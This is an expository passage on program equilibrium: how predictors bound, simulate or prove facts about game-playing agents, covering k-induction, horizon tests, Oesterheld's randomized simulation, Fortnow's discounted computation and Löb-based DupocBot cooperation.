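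Now suppose the agent would stay at 6, instead of returning to 0, if the opponent defected there. It could then spend any number of steps at 6 before moving to 7, so the induction step fails for every *k*. Sheeran and colleagues avoid this by considering only runs that never visit the same state twice. This restriction can't make the proof miss a violation, because cutting the loops out of a run that ends in one leaves a shorter run that ends in the same violation. It also guarantees that, if an agent has finite memory and a property always holds, the proof succeeds for some *k*.

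The restriction makes the formula larger, because it has to require that every two states in the run differ. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the run's length *k*, to about half a million for 1,000 steps. Clarke and colleagues later expressed the condition with a formula whose size grows roughly like *k* log *k*.

Most of the examples that Sheeran and colleagues tried needed only a small *k*, but they expected some systems to be too deep for the method. The counter shows how this can happen. Suppose it has ten bits and still returns to 0 after 5, and the agent defects at 1,000. States 6 to 999 form a chain of 994 safe states that leads to a defection, so the proof needs *k* = 995, although the agent uses only six states. If the author adds the statement "the counter is never above 5", ordinary induction proves it, and it follows that the agent never defects. In proof-carrying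 code, the sender supplies this kind of invariant.

### Why thresholds are hard to use

Two agents with 20 bits of memory each can have 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) joint states, so a predictor that relies only on this count may have to watch that many rounds. Biere and colleagues considered the number of states too large to use as a threshold for most practical problems, which involved tens or hundreds of bits.

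They proposed two smaller bounds. An agent's diameter is the smallest number of steps within which it can get from any state to any other state reachable from it. If the agent can ever defect, it can do so within that many steps. The recurrence diameter is the length of the longest run that does not visit any state twice. This bound can also be used to check promises to do something eventually, but it can be far larger than the diameter. If each of a million states leads directly to all the others, the diameter is 1, but a run can visit all million states before it repeats one.

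The smallest possible threshold is no easier to find than the answer itself. Clarke and colleagues point out that it is 0 if the agent has the property and otherwise the length of the shortest violation. The diameter avoids this circularity because it does not depend on which states are violations. But according to *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths* (2020), exact methods for computing it take more than quadratic time in the number of states. For an agent with 20 bits of memory, that is over a trillion steps.

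Computing the recurrence diameter is harder still. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) notes that the task is NP-hard even when the predictor has a complete list of the states and transitions. If the predictor has only a compact description, such as a program, the task is NEXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked in exponential time.

*Structure-Aware Computing, Partial Quantifier Elimination And SAT* (2024) adds that existing methods for finding the diameter essentially have to compute the set of all reachable states. A predictor with that set wouldn't need the diameter, because it could check directly whether the agent defects in any of those states.

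Some systems do have small thresholds. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) covers algorithms that let a group of computers work together even if some fail. The synchronous algorithms, in which all the computers proceed in rounds, had diameters between 1 and 8. An author who wants others to be able to check an agent could aim for a similar design, or avoid the problem by certifying a time limit.

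### How late do violations come?

Pérez-Acle tested how often a fixed horizon misses violations in programs not designed to defeat it. In Simulation 2, he generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed every program that had not opened the safe by then.

Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. With a horizon of 8 steps, the test wrongly passed none of the unsafe programs of length 4, but this share rose steadily with length and reached 30.2% at length 24. Longer horizons removed the errors quickly:

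| Horizon (steps) | Unsafe programs wrongly passed |
|---|---|
| 8 | up to 30.2%, depending on length |
| 16 | up to 2.9% |
| 32 | up to 0.2% |
| 64 | two programs in total |
| 128 or more | none |

The median unsafe program opened the safe between step 2 and step 6 at every length, and even at length 24, 99.9% of unsafe programs had opened it by step 33. Pérez-Acle left out programs whose behaviour he could not establish, so the zero in the last row does not cover them, and some might open the safe much later.

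The way he generated the programs also made long delays unlikely. The simplest way to delay an action is to count down from some number *d* first, which in his machine postpones the action to step 2*d* + 3. The random programs could only load numbers from 0 to 7, so a single countdown from a loaded number would end by step 17. But a programmer can choose any number, and a program that counts down from 499,999 opens the safe at step 1,000,001, just after a million-step test has approved it. With each extra digit in *d*, the test has to run about ten times as long.

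A longer horizon does not remove all the errors in the confidentiality test. The test runs a program once with each of two secrets and rejects it if the published outputs differ at the horizon. At every horizon from 64 steps up, it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle examined the errors at horizons of 1,024 and 4,096 and found that each program had published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds, so one output was longer whenever the test stopped. The test made no errors on the 305,340 compliant programs whose runs both ended within the horizon. If an agent is certified to stop, a predictor can therefore avoid this error by running the agent to its certified limit.

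### The program that waits for a counterexample

In Simulation 3, Pérez-Acle ran the program that opens the safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The program passed the test at every horizon from 10 steps to a million, by which point it had checked every even number up to 2,000,004. To show that the test could catch such programs, he also ran one that searches for a square number of at least a million, and the test caught it at step 1,001.

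A much longer horizon would not help with the Goldbach program. Mathematicians have already ruled out counterexamples below 4 × 10¹⁸. At a billion even numbers per second, the program would take about 63 years to reach that limit, and the test would produce no new information until then.

A limit on memory would make this a finite question. If the program stored its numbers in 64 bits and stopped at the largest one, it could go no further than about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Mathematicians have already checked a little over a fifth of that range, so a complete search is conceivable, though it would be infeasible with 128 bits.

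A proof can settle such a question without any search. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (September 2026) that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture. The theorem is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. A prime has one such factor, and 8, which is 2 × 2 × 2, has three. The proof has passed the proof checker Lean. A program might search for an exception to this theorem and open the safe if it finds one. Before the proof, a predictor could only have watched the program and waited. Now the program's author can certify that it will never open the safe, by combining the Lean proof with a proof that the code performs the search correctly.

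### An agent that looks ahead

An agent can also have its own horizon if it chooses each move by searching a fixed number of moves ahead. This number is called its lookahead, and the agent's author can certify it. The lookahead limits how far ahead the agent searches before each move, but not how long it may wait before defecting.

Suppose that an agent plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Before each round, the agent works out its total payoff over the next two rounds for each possible plan, and then makes the first move of the best one. When tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, the plans compare as follows:

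| Plan | Payoff over two rounds |
|---|---|
| Cooperate, then cooperate | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Cooperate, then defect | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Defect, then cooperate | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Defect, then defect | 3 + 0 = 3 |

The agent cooperates, planning to defect in the next round. In the next round it plans again, finds the same four totals and cooperates once more. It keeps putting off the defection until round 100, when only one round is left and defecting scores higher. A predictor that tested the agent for 99 rounds would never see it defect, although the agent's lookahead is only two.

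The short lookahead makes each decision easy to reproduce. The agent considers two positions one round ahead and four positions two rounds ahead, so a predictor can work out all 100 of its moves by examining 99 × 6 + 2 = 596 positions.

In general, an agent that searches *d* moves ahead, with *b* choices at each move, examines

b + b² + … + bᵈ = b(bᵈ − 1) / (b − 1)

positions per decision. With 30 choices per move and a computer that examines a million positions per second, this gives:

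| Lookahead *d* | Positions | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 930 | 0.001 seconds |
| 4 | 837,930 | 0.8 seconds |
| 6 | 754 million | 13 minutes |
| 8 | 679 billion | 8 days |
| 10 | 611 trillion | 19 years |

The agent needs this time too, so a predictor with an equally fast computer can keep up by repeating the search. If the agent has to move within a minute, it can search at most five moves ahead by this method, and the predictor can reproduce its decision within a minute.

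The predictor can often use less computation than the agent, because it only needs the agent's choice and can find it by a different method. Against an opponent with five states, an agent with two choices per round and a lookahead of 20 rounds would examine about 2.1 million positions. At any depth, however, the opponent is in one of only five states, and the best continuation depends only on that state and the number of rounds left to plan. A predictor that works backwards from the last round therefore needs at most 5 × 20 × 2 = 200 comparisons.

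In games where two players take turns and one player's gain is the other's loss, alpha-beta pruning finds the same best move while skipping replies that cannot affect the choice. If it examines the best moves first, it looks at about 1.6 million final positions for *b* = 30 and *d* = 8, instead of 656 billion. In practice it saves less, because nobody knows the best order in advance.

A certified limit on how many steps ahead an agent looks limits its running time only if the certificate also limits the number of choices and the work done at each position. An agent that looks one move ahead can still run forever if it evaluates the resulting position with a program that never stops. The work at each position can also become very large if the agent predicts its opponent's reply by running the opponent's search, especially when that search includes running the agent.

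## Can two agents with known limits simulate each other?

Suppose two agents, A and B, each run the other's program to the end before acting. A must run all of B's steps and then play, so it takes at least one more step than B. B likewise takes at least one more step than A. Two finite numbers cannot each be larger than the other, so neither agent ever plays.

Certificates do not remove this obstacle. If A provably stops within a million steps against every opponent, it has to break off simulations that take too long. Suppose A and B both have this limit, and each simulates the other for up to 999,000 steps, copies its action if there is one, and otherwise plays a default. Each agent spends its first 999,000 steps simulating, so neither sees the other act before breaking off the simulation. Both play the default without having learned anything about each other. If the default is to defect,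 they both defect, although each would have copied a cooperative move. If the default is to cooperate, they both cooperate, but an opponent that waits 999,500 steps before defecting can exploit either of them.

The argument applies only to agents that run each other step by step. Naive mutual simulation may never end, which is partly why Duclaux and colleagues concentrate on agents that search for proofs about each other.

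### Wolpert's theorem

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) shows that some mutual predictions are impossible even with unlimited computing power. Wolpert describes a device by its setup, which includes the question it has to answer, and its conclusion, which is yes or no. A device can infer a variable if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the variable have this value?" Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Wolpert proves that at most one of any two distinguishable devices can infer the other's conclusion.

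Suppose, for contradiction, that two distinguishable devices could each predict what the other will conclude. Then some setup of device 1 guarantees a correct answer to "Will device 2 conclude yes?", and some setup of device 2 guarantees a correct answer to "Will device 1 conclude no?" Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups can occur together. Device 1 then concludes yes exactly when device 2 does, and device 2 concludes yes exactly when device 1 concludes no. Device 1 would therefore have to conclude yes exactly when it concludes no, which is impossible.

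The theorem does not depend on time, so it would hold even for machines that could solve the halting problem. It does require the devices to be distinguishable, because Wolpert shows that two devices can infer each other if the setup of one restricts the setup of the other. He also considers a stronger ability, in which one device can force the other into any chosen setup and still infer its conclusion. No two devices can both have this ability over each other, whether or not they are distinguishable.

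The contradiction arises because one device matches the other while the other does the opposite. Two agents that copy each other cause no contradiction, since "both cooperate" and "both defect" are each consistent. Wolpert's theorem therefore does not rule out a pair of copying agents predicting each other correctly in a particular match. The only obstacle is that their simulation of each other never ends.

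Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, present a laboratory version of Wolpert's limit with explicit time bounds. A controller runs a predictor on the description of the experiment itself to forecast which of two detectors a photon will hit. It then adjusts an interferometer so that the photon hits the other one.

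This experiment is an optical version of the contrary agent. It defeats one predictor but adds nothing new about two devices that try to infer each other. As with the clocked version of that agent, a predictor with a slightly higher time limit than the experiment could simulate it and predict the result correctly. Wani and colleagues argue that randomness would not help the predictor, because the controller reacts to whatever forecast the predictor produces. Their argument holds for a forecast made inside the experiment, but not for one made by an outside predictor with a private coin.

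They acknowledge that the obstruction is computational, not quantum, and that it concerns only the worst case. Their remedy is to prevent an experiment's description from influencing its controls during the same run. This remedy would not work in a program game, because the agents are supposed to act on what they find in code.

### Letting only one agent predict

If agent A is limited to two million steps and agent B to one million, A can simulate B to the end. B cannot do the same to A, so it has to act without a simulation.

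In some games, two players can cooperate even if only one simulates the other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example in which player 1 has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to player 2. Sending doubles the money, and player 2 then either keeps all 6 dollars or returns 4. Player 2 submits a program that always returns 4. Player 1 submits one that runs player 2's program twice and sends the money only if it returns 4 both times. Player 1 ends up with 4 dollars and player 2 with 2, and neither can gain by switching to another program.

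Player 1 needs two runs because player 2 might randomise. With a single run, a program that kept everything one time in four would pass the test three times in four and collect an average of 3 dollars each time it passed, or 2.25 dollars overall. With two runs, it would pass only nine times in sixteen and average about 1.69 dollars overall, less than the 2 dollars it would get by always being fair.

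In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players are tempted to defect. If A copies B's move, B's owner does best to submit a program that cooperates. But if B cooperates without examining A, A's owner can replace A with a program that defects and get a payoff of 3 instead of 2.

### Limiting the depth of the simulation

Each agent can also end the regress by modeling the other as shallower than itself. An agent of depth 0 acts without predicting anything, and an agent of depth *d* treats its opponent as an agent of depth *d* − 1. The simulation then always ends, but an agent's model of its opponent may be wrong.

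Suppose two delivery robots meet at a single-lane bridge. Each can go or wait, and each does better by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses. A robot of depth 0 goes.

| Depth | What the robot expects the other to do | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no prediction | goes |
| 1 | go | waits |
| 2 | wait | goes |

If both robots have depth 2, each expects the other to wait, and they collide. If both have depth 3, each expects the other to go, and both wait. Certificates of depth do not prevent this. At depth 2, each robot can verify that the other also has depth 2 and infer that its own model is wrong, but it would need depth 3 to run a better one. A robot's model is right when the robot is exactly one level deeper than the other, which requires unequal limits.

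Copying agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma have less trouble with this. If depth 0 cooperates and every deeper agent copies its forecast, agents of all depths cooperate with each other, so the forecast is right even though the model has the wrong depth. But an agent has to give the simulated program a depth, which an opponent can exploit. A program that cooperates at depth 1 and defects at depth 2 gets a payoff of 3 against a copying agent of depth 2.

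### Recognising a copy

CliqueBot compares the two programs' texts instead of simulating its opponent. The comparison takes little time, so a limit is easy to certify, but trivial differences between the texts prevent cooperation. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld gives the example of one author who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". These two programs defect against each other. Authors who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but this is harder when they work at different times or when their programs also have other jobs to do.

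Looser tests of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. The winner, as he remembers it, included such words in its code but defected.

### Stopping at random

Oesterheld's own solution keeps the simulation and makes it end by chance. As Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, describes it, the agent cooperates outright with some small probability *e*, and otherwise does what its opponent does against it:

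```
E(opponent):
    with probability e:  play C
    otherwise:           run opponent(E) and play its action
```

When two such agents meet, the first will usually run the second, which will usually run the first again, and so on. Eventually one of these runs cooperates without running its opponent. The run that started it copies this move, as does each earlier run, back to the original agent. Two copies therefore cooperate with probability 1. Differences in the spacing or wording of their code don't matter, because the agent responds only to what its opponent does. The agent can also respond to an opponent whose code is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network, as long as it can run that code.

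Let R be the average number of runs, including the agent's own. There is always one run, and with probability 1 − *e* it starts another that is in the same position. So

R = 1 + (1 − e)R, which gives R = 1/e.

The simulation goes deeper than N runs only if each of the first N runs starts another simulation, which has probability (1 − *e*)^N. With *e* = 0.05, the simulation takes 20 runs on average, and the chance that it takes more than 200 is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.0035%.

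An author can therefore put a clock on the agent that leaves time for 200 runs, and certify the agent like any other clocked program. If each run needs 10,000 steps of its own, the limit is about two million steps. Against a copy of itself, the agent would run out of time about once in 28,500 matches. Its default action should be D, so that an opponent gains nothing by stalling.

This calculation assumes that an agent can call the opponent's code directly. If each agent instead interprets the other's code, and every simulated step takes 1.1 real steps, the overhead multiplies at each level. After 200 levels, one simulated step takes about 190 million real steps. With *e* = 0.05, the average running time would be infinite, because the work grows by 10% per level while the chance of reaching each level falls by only 5%. The rules of the game could avoid this overhead by providing an instruction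 that runs the opponent at full speed. Each run also has to draw a new random number, since a chain of simulations that reused the same number would either stop at once or never stop.

The agent also has to ensure that its opponent gains nothing by defecting. With the payoffs used so far, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. An opponent that defects with probability *q* gains *q* on average by not cooperating. But the agent copies a simulated defection with probability (1 − *e*)*q*, which lowers the opponent's average payoff by 3(1 − *e*)*q*. Defecting therefore benefits the opponent only if *e* is above 2/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives the same bound and adds that only one of the two agents needs a positive *e*. The other can simulate every time, because its partner will eventually end the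 chain of simulations.

The choice of *e* is a compromise between running time and losses to defectors:

| *e* | Average number of runs | Depth exceeded less than once in 10,000 matches | Payoff of a defector | Agent's payoff against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 14 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 180 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 1,838 | 0.015 | −0.005 |

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, found this back-and-forth simulation wasteful when *e* is small. Oesterheld agreed and suggested that an agent could analyse the opponent's code before running it.

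Wolpert's contradiction comes back when this copying agent meets one that simulates it and does the opposite. The simulation still ends, but the forecasts are nearly worthless. If *p* is the probability that the copying agent cooperates, the contrary agent cooperates with probability 1 − *p*, so *p* = *e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*). This gives *p* = 1/(2 − *e*), or about 51% for *e* = 0.05. Each agent's simulation is independent of what the other actually does, so its forecast is right about half the time. The contrary agent gets only about 1.05 on average, when it would have got 2 by cooperating.

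### More players and more outcomes

Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat, with each nested run as a round. Other strategies for repeated games also translate into programs, but only if they depend solely on the opponent's last action.

With three players, the method can break down. If each run simulates both other players with probability 1 − *e*, it starts 1.9 new runs on average when *e* is 0.05, and the number of runs tends to grow without bound. The probability *s* that the process ends satisfies *s* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*s*², and the relevant solution is *s* = *e*/(1 − *e*), or about 5%. In some games, simulating one other player chosen at random is enough. This fails when the punishment has to target a particular player, because the agent cannot tell whether the player it saw defect did so first or was punishing someone else.

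Cooper and colleagues fix this by having each agent decide in advance how deep its simulation will go. The agent reads down a list of random numbers until it finds one below *e*, and the position of that number sets how many earlier rounds it simulates. It then runs all the players, including itself, on shortened versions of the list, which puts them in earlier rounds. A simulated program can determine how many rounds came before it but not how many come after, so it cannot determine whether it is in a simulation. The agent then chooses its action based on the complete history of the simulated rounds.

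The payoffs such agents can sustain depend on whether they all read the same random list. If they do, they can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their actions, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could hold them to. A referee could provide the list by publishing random numbers after everyone has submitted a program.

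Without a shared list, the same is true only of some games, including those where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is one example. In these games, the agents can sustain all payoffs that the players could reach by acting independently, again if each player gets more than the others could hold them down to.

A game about three pirates with 30 gold pieces shows what can go wrong without shared randomness. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others nothing, but if two pirates hire a lawyer, everybody gets 9. Suppose that pirate 1 defects three times in four. Without shared randomness, each of the others detects this at most three times in four, independently of each other, so both hire a lawyer at most nine times in sixteen. Pirate 1 then averages 10.75. If the others punish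 by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based programs can sustain full cooperation without shared randomness, as long as nobody can punish by using a program that never halts. An identical-code test can sustain it, because the test detects any change to a program with certainty.

These agents stop with probability 1, but for small *e* their average running time is infinite because they repeat the same simulations. With three players and 20 earlier rounds, an agent that followed the method literally would start about 1.1 trillion runs, of which only 60 are different. If the agent stores and reuses each result, its average running time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/*e*, provided that choosing an action from the history is fast. An author who wants to certify a practical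 limit would have to include this storage.

### Charging for time

*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) lets programs run for any length of time but reduces a player's payoff the longer its program runs. If the program takes *t* steps, the payoff is multiplied by δ^t, where δ is slightly below 1. A player whose program never stops gets 0, the lowest possible payoff in these games. With the suggested δ of 1 − 10⁻¹², a million steps reduce the payoff by a millionth, and a trillion steps reduce it by 63%. Players therefore have an incentive to submit programs that stop, so no certificate is needed.

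In Fortnow's equilibrium, each program first tests whether the opponent's code is the expected one. If it is, both carry out an agreed plan; otherwise, the program simulates the opponent and picks the action that is worst for the opponent. A deviating program cannot avoid this punishment by simulating in return, because it would then run forever and get nothing. Since the punishing program computes the deviator's move before choosing its own, these threats are harsher than Tennenholtz's and can sustain more outcomes. The payoffs can come as close as desired to the agreed ones if δ is close enough to 1.

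The plan is as fragile as CliqueBot. If two players write slightly different versions, each program treats the other as a deviator and simulates it. Neither program stops, so both players get 0. In Fortnow's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection would have given them 1 each.

Randomly stopped simulation would avoid that fragility, but it fails if computation time reduces a player's payoff. Against Oesterheld's agent, a program that cooperates immediately gets the same payoff, before any deduction for time, as one that simulates first, and it uses fewer steps. A player would therefore switch to unconditional cooperation, and the other player could then defect. A certified limit does not create this incentive to skip simulation, because steps below the limit do not reduce the payoff.

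## Can agents use proofs about each other instead of simulation?

Instead of running its opponent, an agent can look for a proof of what the opponent will do. The standard example is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

```
DupocBot_k(opponent):
    look for a proof, at most k characters long,
        that opponent(DupocBot_k) plays C
    if there is one:  play C
    otherwise:        play D
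```

The number *k* is the agent's proof budget. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) analyse the simplest version in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, where the agent runs a proof checker on every string of up to *k* characters. There are finitely many such strings, so DupocBot always stops.

If the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But it can recognise cooperation only if its proof budget *k* is large enough. With *k* = 10 characters, it defects even against an unconditional cooperator, because the proof that this agent cooperates is longer than ten characters. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is more than enough to prove facts this simple.

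Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. This is hard to see because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks like the endless regress of mutual simulation. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, around 95% expected both proof searches to fail and both agents to defect.

### Löb's theorem

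The explanation is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that can express statements about their own proofs. One such system is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A proof is a string of symbols, and a number can encode any string, so a statement about proofs can take the form of a statement about numbers. Let □p stand for "p has a proof in the system". Löb's theorem is:

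If the system proves □p → p, then it proves p.

The statement □p → p means "if p has a proof, then p is true". Anyone who trusts the system believes this for every p, but the system can prove it only for those p it can also prove outright. If p is "0 = 1", then □p → p means that the system contains no contradiction. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

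Suppose for now that two DupocBots have no limit on the length of proofs, and let p be "DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself". If p has a proof, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, so p will be true. This follows directly from the code, so the system can prove □p → p. By Löb's theorem it can then prove p, so both agents find a proof and cooperate.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues published this result in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), where they called the agent FairBot and credited Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof. Without a limit on its search, FairBot is not a usable program, because the search never ends when no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues treated their agents as formulas of arithmetic and left it to the reader to construct bounded versions.

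### The version for bounded proofs

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, worked out the bounded version, which appeared in a journal in 2019. Let □ₙp stand for "p has a proof of at most *n* characters". Let p(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*, and let *f* be a computable function that grows faster than any multiple of log *k*. Suppose the system proves that, for every *k* above some number,

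□_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

Then there is a threshold such that the system proves p(*k*) for every *k* above it.

This form of the theorem makes four assumptions about the proof system:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write a number *k* in about log *k* characters, as binary notation does.
- Its proofs may define abbreviations.
- If a statement has a proof of *n* characters, the system can prove that such a proof exists in at most *en* characters, where *e* is a constant. It does this by checking the original proof line by line.

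For DupocBot, p(*k*) is "DupocBot with budget *k* cooperates with a copy of itself", and *f*(*k*) is simply *k*. The code guarantees that □ₖp(*k*) → p(*k*), so the theorem applies. Its proof shows how the agents escape the regress:

1. Construct a sentence ψ(*k*) that means "if ψ(*k*) has a proof of at most √*k* characters, then p(*k*)". A sentence can refer to itself in this way for much the same reason that a program can contain its own code.
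2. Suppose that ψ(*k*) does have a proof of at most √*k* characters. The system can then prove that this proof exists, in at most *e*√*k* characters. Together, the two proofs establish p(*k*), because ψ(*k*) is an "if … then" statement and the second proof supplies the "if" part. The combined proof has about (1 + *e*)√*k* characters, plus a small multiple of log *k*. For large *k* this is less than *k*.
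3. DupocBot cooperates if p(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters. So p(*k*) is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if ψ(*k*) has a proof of at most √*k* characters, then p(*k*). But this is ψ(*k*) itself. The system can carry out the same reasoning, so it has a single proof, of fixed length, that ψ(*k*) holds for every large *k*.
5. To prove ψ(*k*) for one particular *k*, the system only has to insert that number into the general proof, which takes about log *k* more characters. For large *k* the total is below √*k*.
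6. So ψ(*k*) really does have the short proof supposed in step 2. It follows that p(*k*) has a proof within the budget, and both agents find one and cooperate.

For example, suppose *e* is 10 and the proof in step 5 takes 10,000 characters. Then √*k* must be at least 10,000, so *k* must be at least 100 million. The combined proof in step 2 takes about 110,000 characters, far below the budget. These figures are invented because the theorem proves that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value.

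### Agents with different code

The only fact the argument uses about the agents is that each cooperates if a short enough proof of the other's cooperation exists, so they do not need to be copies of each other. Let A mean "agent 1 cooperates with agent 2" and B mean "agent 2 cooperates with agent 1". Without budgets, the two programs guarantee □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, both agents cooperate.

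Barasz and colleagues point out that the agents can be written in different programming languages. The agents can even search for proofs in different formal systems, provided that both systems can prove everything provable in some common system strong enough for this argument.

Critch proved a similar result for agents with budgets, even when the two budgets differ. A proof about an opponent has to mention the opponent's budget, which can be a very long number, so he gives each agent an extra allowance that grows with the length of its opponent's code. If the code has ℓ characters, an allowance of 7ℓ² is enough under the assumptions above. For an opponent of 2,000 characters, this adds 28 million characters. If two agents each cooperate whenever a proof of the allowed length shows that the other will cooperate, they will cooperate with each other once both their budgets exceed some threshold.

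The agents can also act at random. Critch and colleagues describe one that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. If *q* is at least 0.5, two of these agents both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1. For *q* = 0.95, that is at least 90%, or 90.25% if their random choices are independent.

### Searching for cooperation or for defection

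Before this work on bounded proofs, *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) proposed another way for programs with different texts to cooperate. It represents each strategy as a decision tree whose branches depend on conditions about what the other players do. An outcome is coherent if these conditions justify every decision in it. A program can use model checking to test whether its opponent's behaviour meets a condition. Deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete.

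Two players who copy each other have two coherent outcomes, and a copier paired with a player who does the opposite has none. Van der Hoek and colleagues give a condition under which exactly one coherent outcome exists, but Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several or none, so the method does not give an agent an action to play.

A bounded search for proofs always leads to an action, which can depend on what the agent tries to prove. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") is the mirror image of DupocBot:

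```
CupodBot_k(opponent):
    look for a proof, at most k characters long,
        that opponent(CupodBot_k) plays D
    if there is one:  play D
    otherwise:        play C
```

Two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other. The bounded theorem applies to "both defect" just as it does to "both cooperate", so each bot finds a proof that the other will defect. They get 0 each, while two DupocBots get 2 each. CupodBot does worse against its copy even though it looks more generous than DupocBot, since it cooperates by default and never defects against an agent that cooperates with it.

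### What the search costs

DupocBot's author can easily certify a time limit, because the number of strings to check is finite. But the limit, like those implied by memory limits, is far longer than any opponent could wait. Critch and colleagues' published search procedure uses 100 different characters, so there are about 100^*k* strings to try. For *k* = 10, a computer that checks a billion strings per second would need about 3,200 years, and almost no interesting proof fits in 10 characters.

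A successful search can end much earlier, because the agent tries short strings first and stops at the first proof. Its running time is exponential in the length of the shortest proof, not in *k*. Only a failed search goes through every string, but the certified limit has to allow for failure. Even a successful search is infeasible if the shortest proof has thousands of characters. Oesterheld gave this long running time as one reason for preferring simulation.

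Critch and colleagues reply that their theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both DupocBots begin with the known proof that they cooperate with each other, they finish in a fraction of a second. With other opponents, the agents would need the heuristics that ordinary theorem provers use. Critch and colleagues conjecture that such a version could run on a present-day retail computer, but leave building it as an open problem.

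The bounded theorem, however, requires the agent to cooperate if *any* proof exists within the budget. An agent that runs a short heuristic search over a few promising candidates might miss the proof, so its author has to show separately that the heuristic finds it.

### Letting the opponent supply the proof

As in proof-carrying code, the opponent could attach a proof that it will cooperate, so the agent would only have to check the proof instead of searching for one. Checking takes time roughly proportional to the proof's length, so the agent could quickly check a proof of 10,000 characters.

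If DupocBot tries the supplied proof first and then falls back on its full search, it plays the same action as before, only sooner, but its certified limit still has to cover the full search. To get a short limit, the agent must defect as soon as the supplied proof fails the check. Each agent's action then depends on the proof it receives, so a proof that agent 1 will cooperate has to take into account the proof that agent 2 sends, and vice versa. The two proofs can't both contain each other in full, because each would then be longer than the other. They would have to refer to each other indirectly, perhaps with a self-referring sentence like ψ.

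Critch and colleagues describe something close to this idea, a "cooperative affidavit" for human institutions. Two institutions are each willing to cooperate once they know that the other will. They inspect each other's rules and staff, then sign a document predicting that both will cooperate. The members of each institution read it, conclude that the other institution will cooperate, and cooperate themselves, so the prediction comes true without enforcement. The argument is circular, but the bounded theorem shows that some arguments of this kind are valid.

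The affidavit corresponds to a formal proof that refers directly to itself, without using ψ. Critch and colleagues conjectured that Löb's theorem has such a proof, but did not find one. Neither they nor Duclaux and colleagues define agents that exchange proofs and defect if the check fails. So the most practical form of proof-based cooperation, which needs little or no search, still lacks a worked-out theory.

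### DupocBot against its mirror image

Critch and colleagues also could not prove what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, but they conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The two programs are mirror images, with C and D swapped, but this does not prove that they play opposite actions, because the proof checker inside them does not treat C and D symmetrically. If it represents C by 0 and D by 1, for example, a fact about C may have a shorter proof than the corresponding fact about D, and only one of the two proofs may fit the budget.

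Duclaux and colleagues settled the question by constructing a proof system that treats both actions alike. They add two constants to Peano arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1. The axiom does not fix which is which. If someone exchanges the two constants throughout a valid proof, the result is a valid proof of the same length. The outcome then follows in four steps:

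1. Exchanging C and D everywhere in DupocBot's code, including in the statement it tries to prove, turns it into CupodBot. The same exchange turns CupodBot into DupocBot.
2. Each search succeeds exactly when its mirror image does. Exchanging C and D in both programs therefore exchanges the actions they play.
3. So if DupocBot plays C against CupodBot, CupodBot plays D against DupocBot, and if DupocBot plays D, CupodBot plays C.
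4. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, which rules out the first case. DupocBot therefore defects, and CupodBot cooperates.

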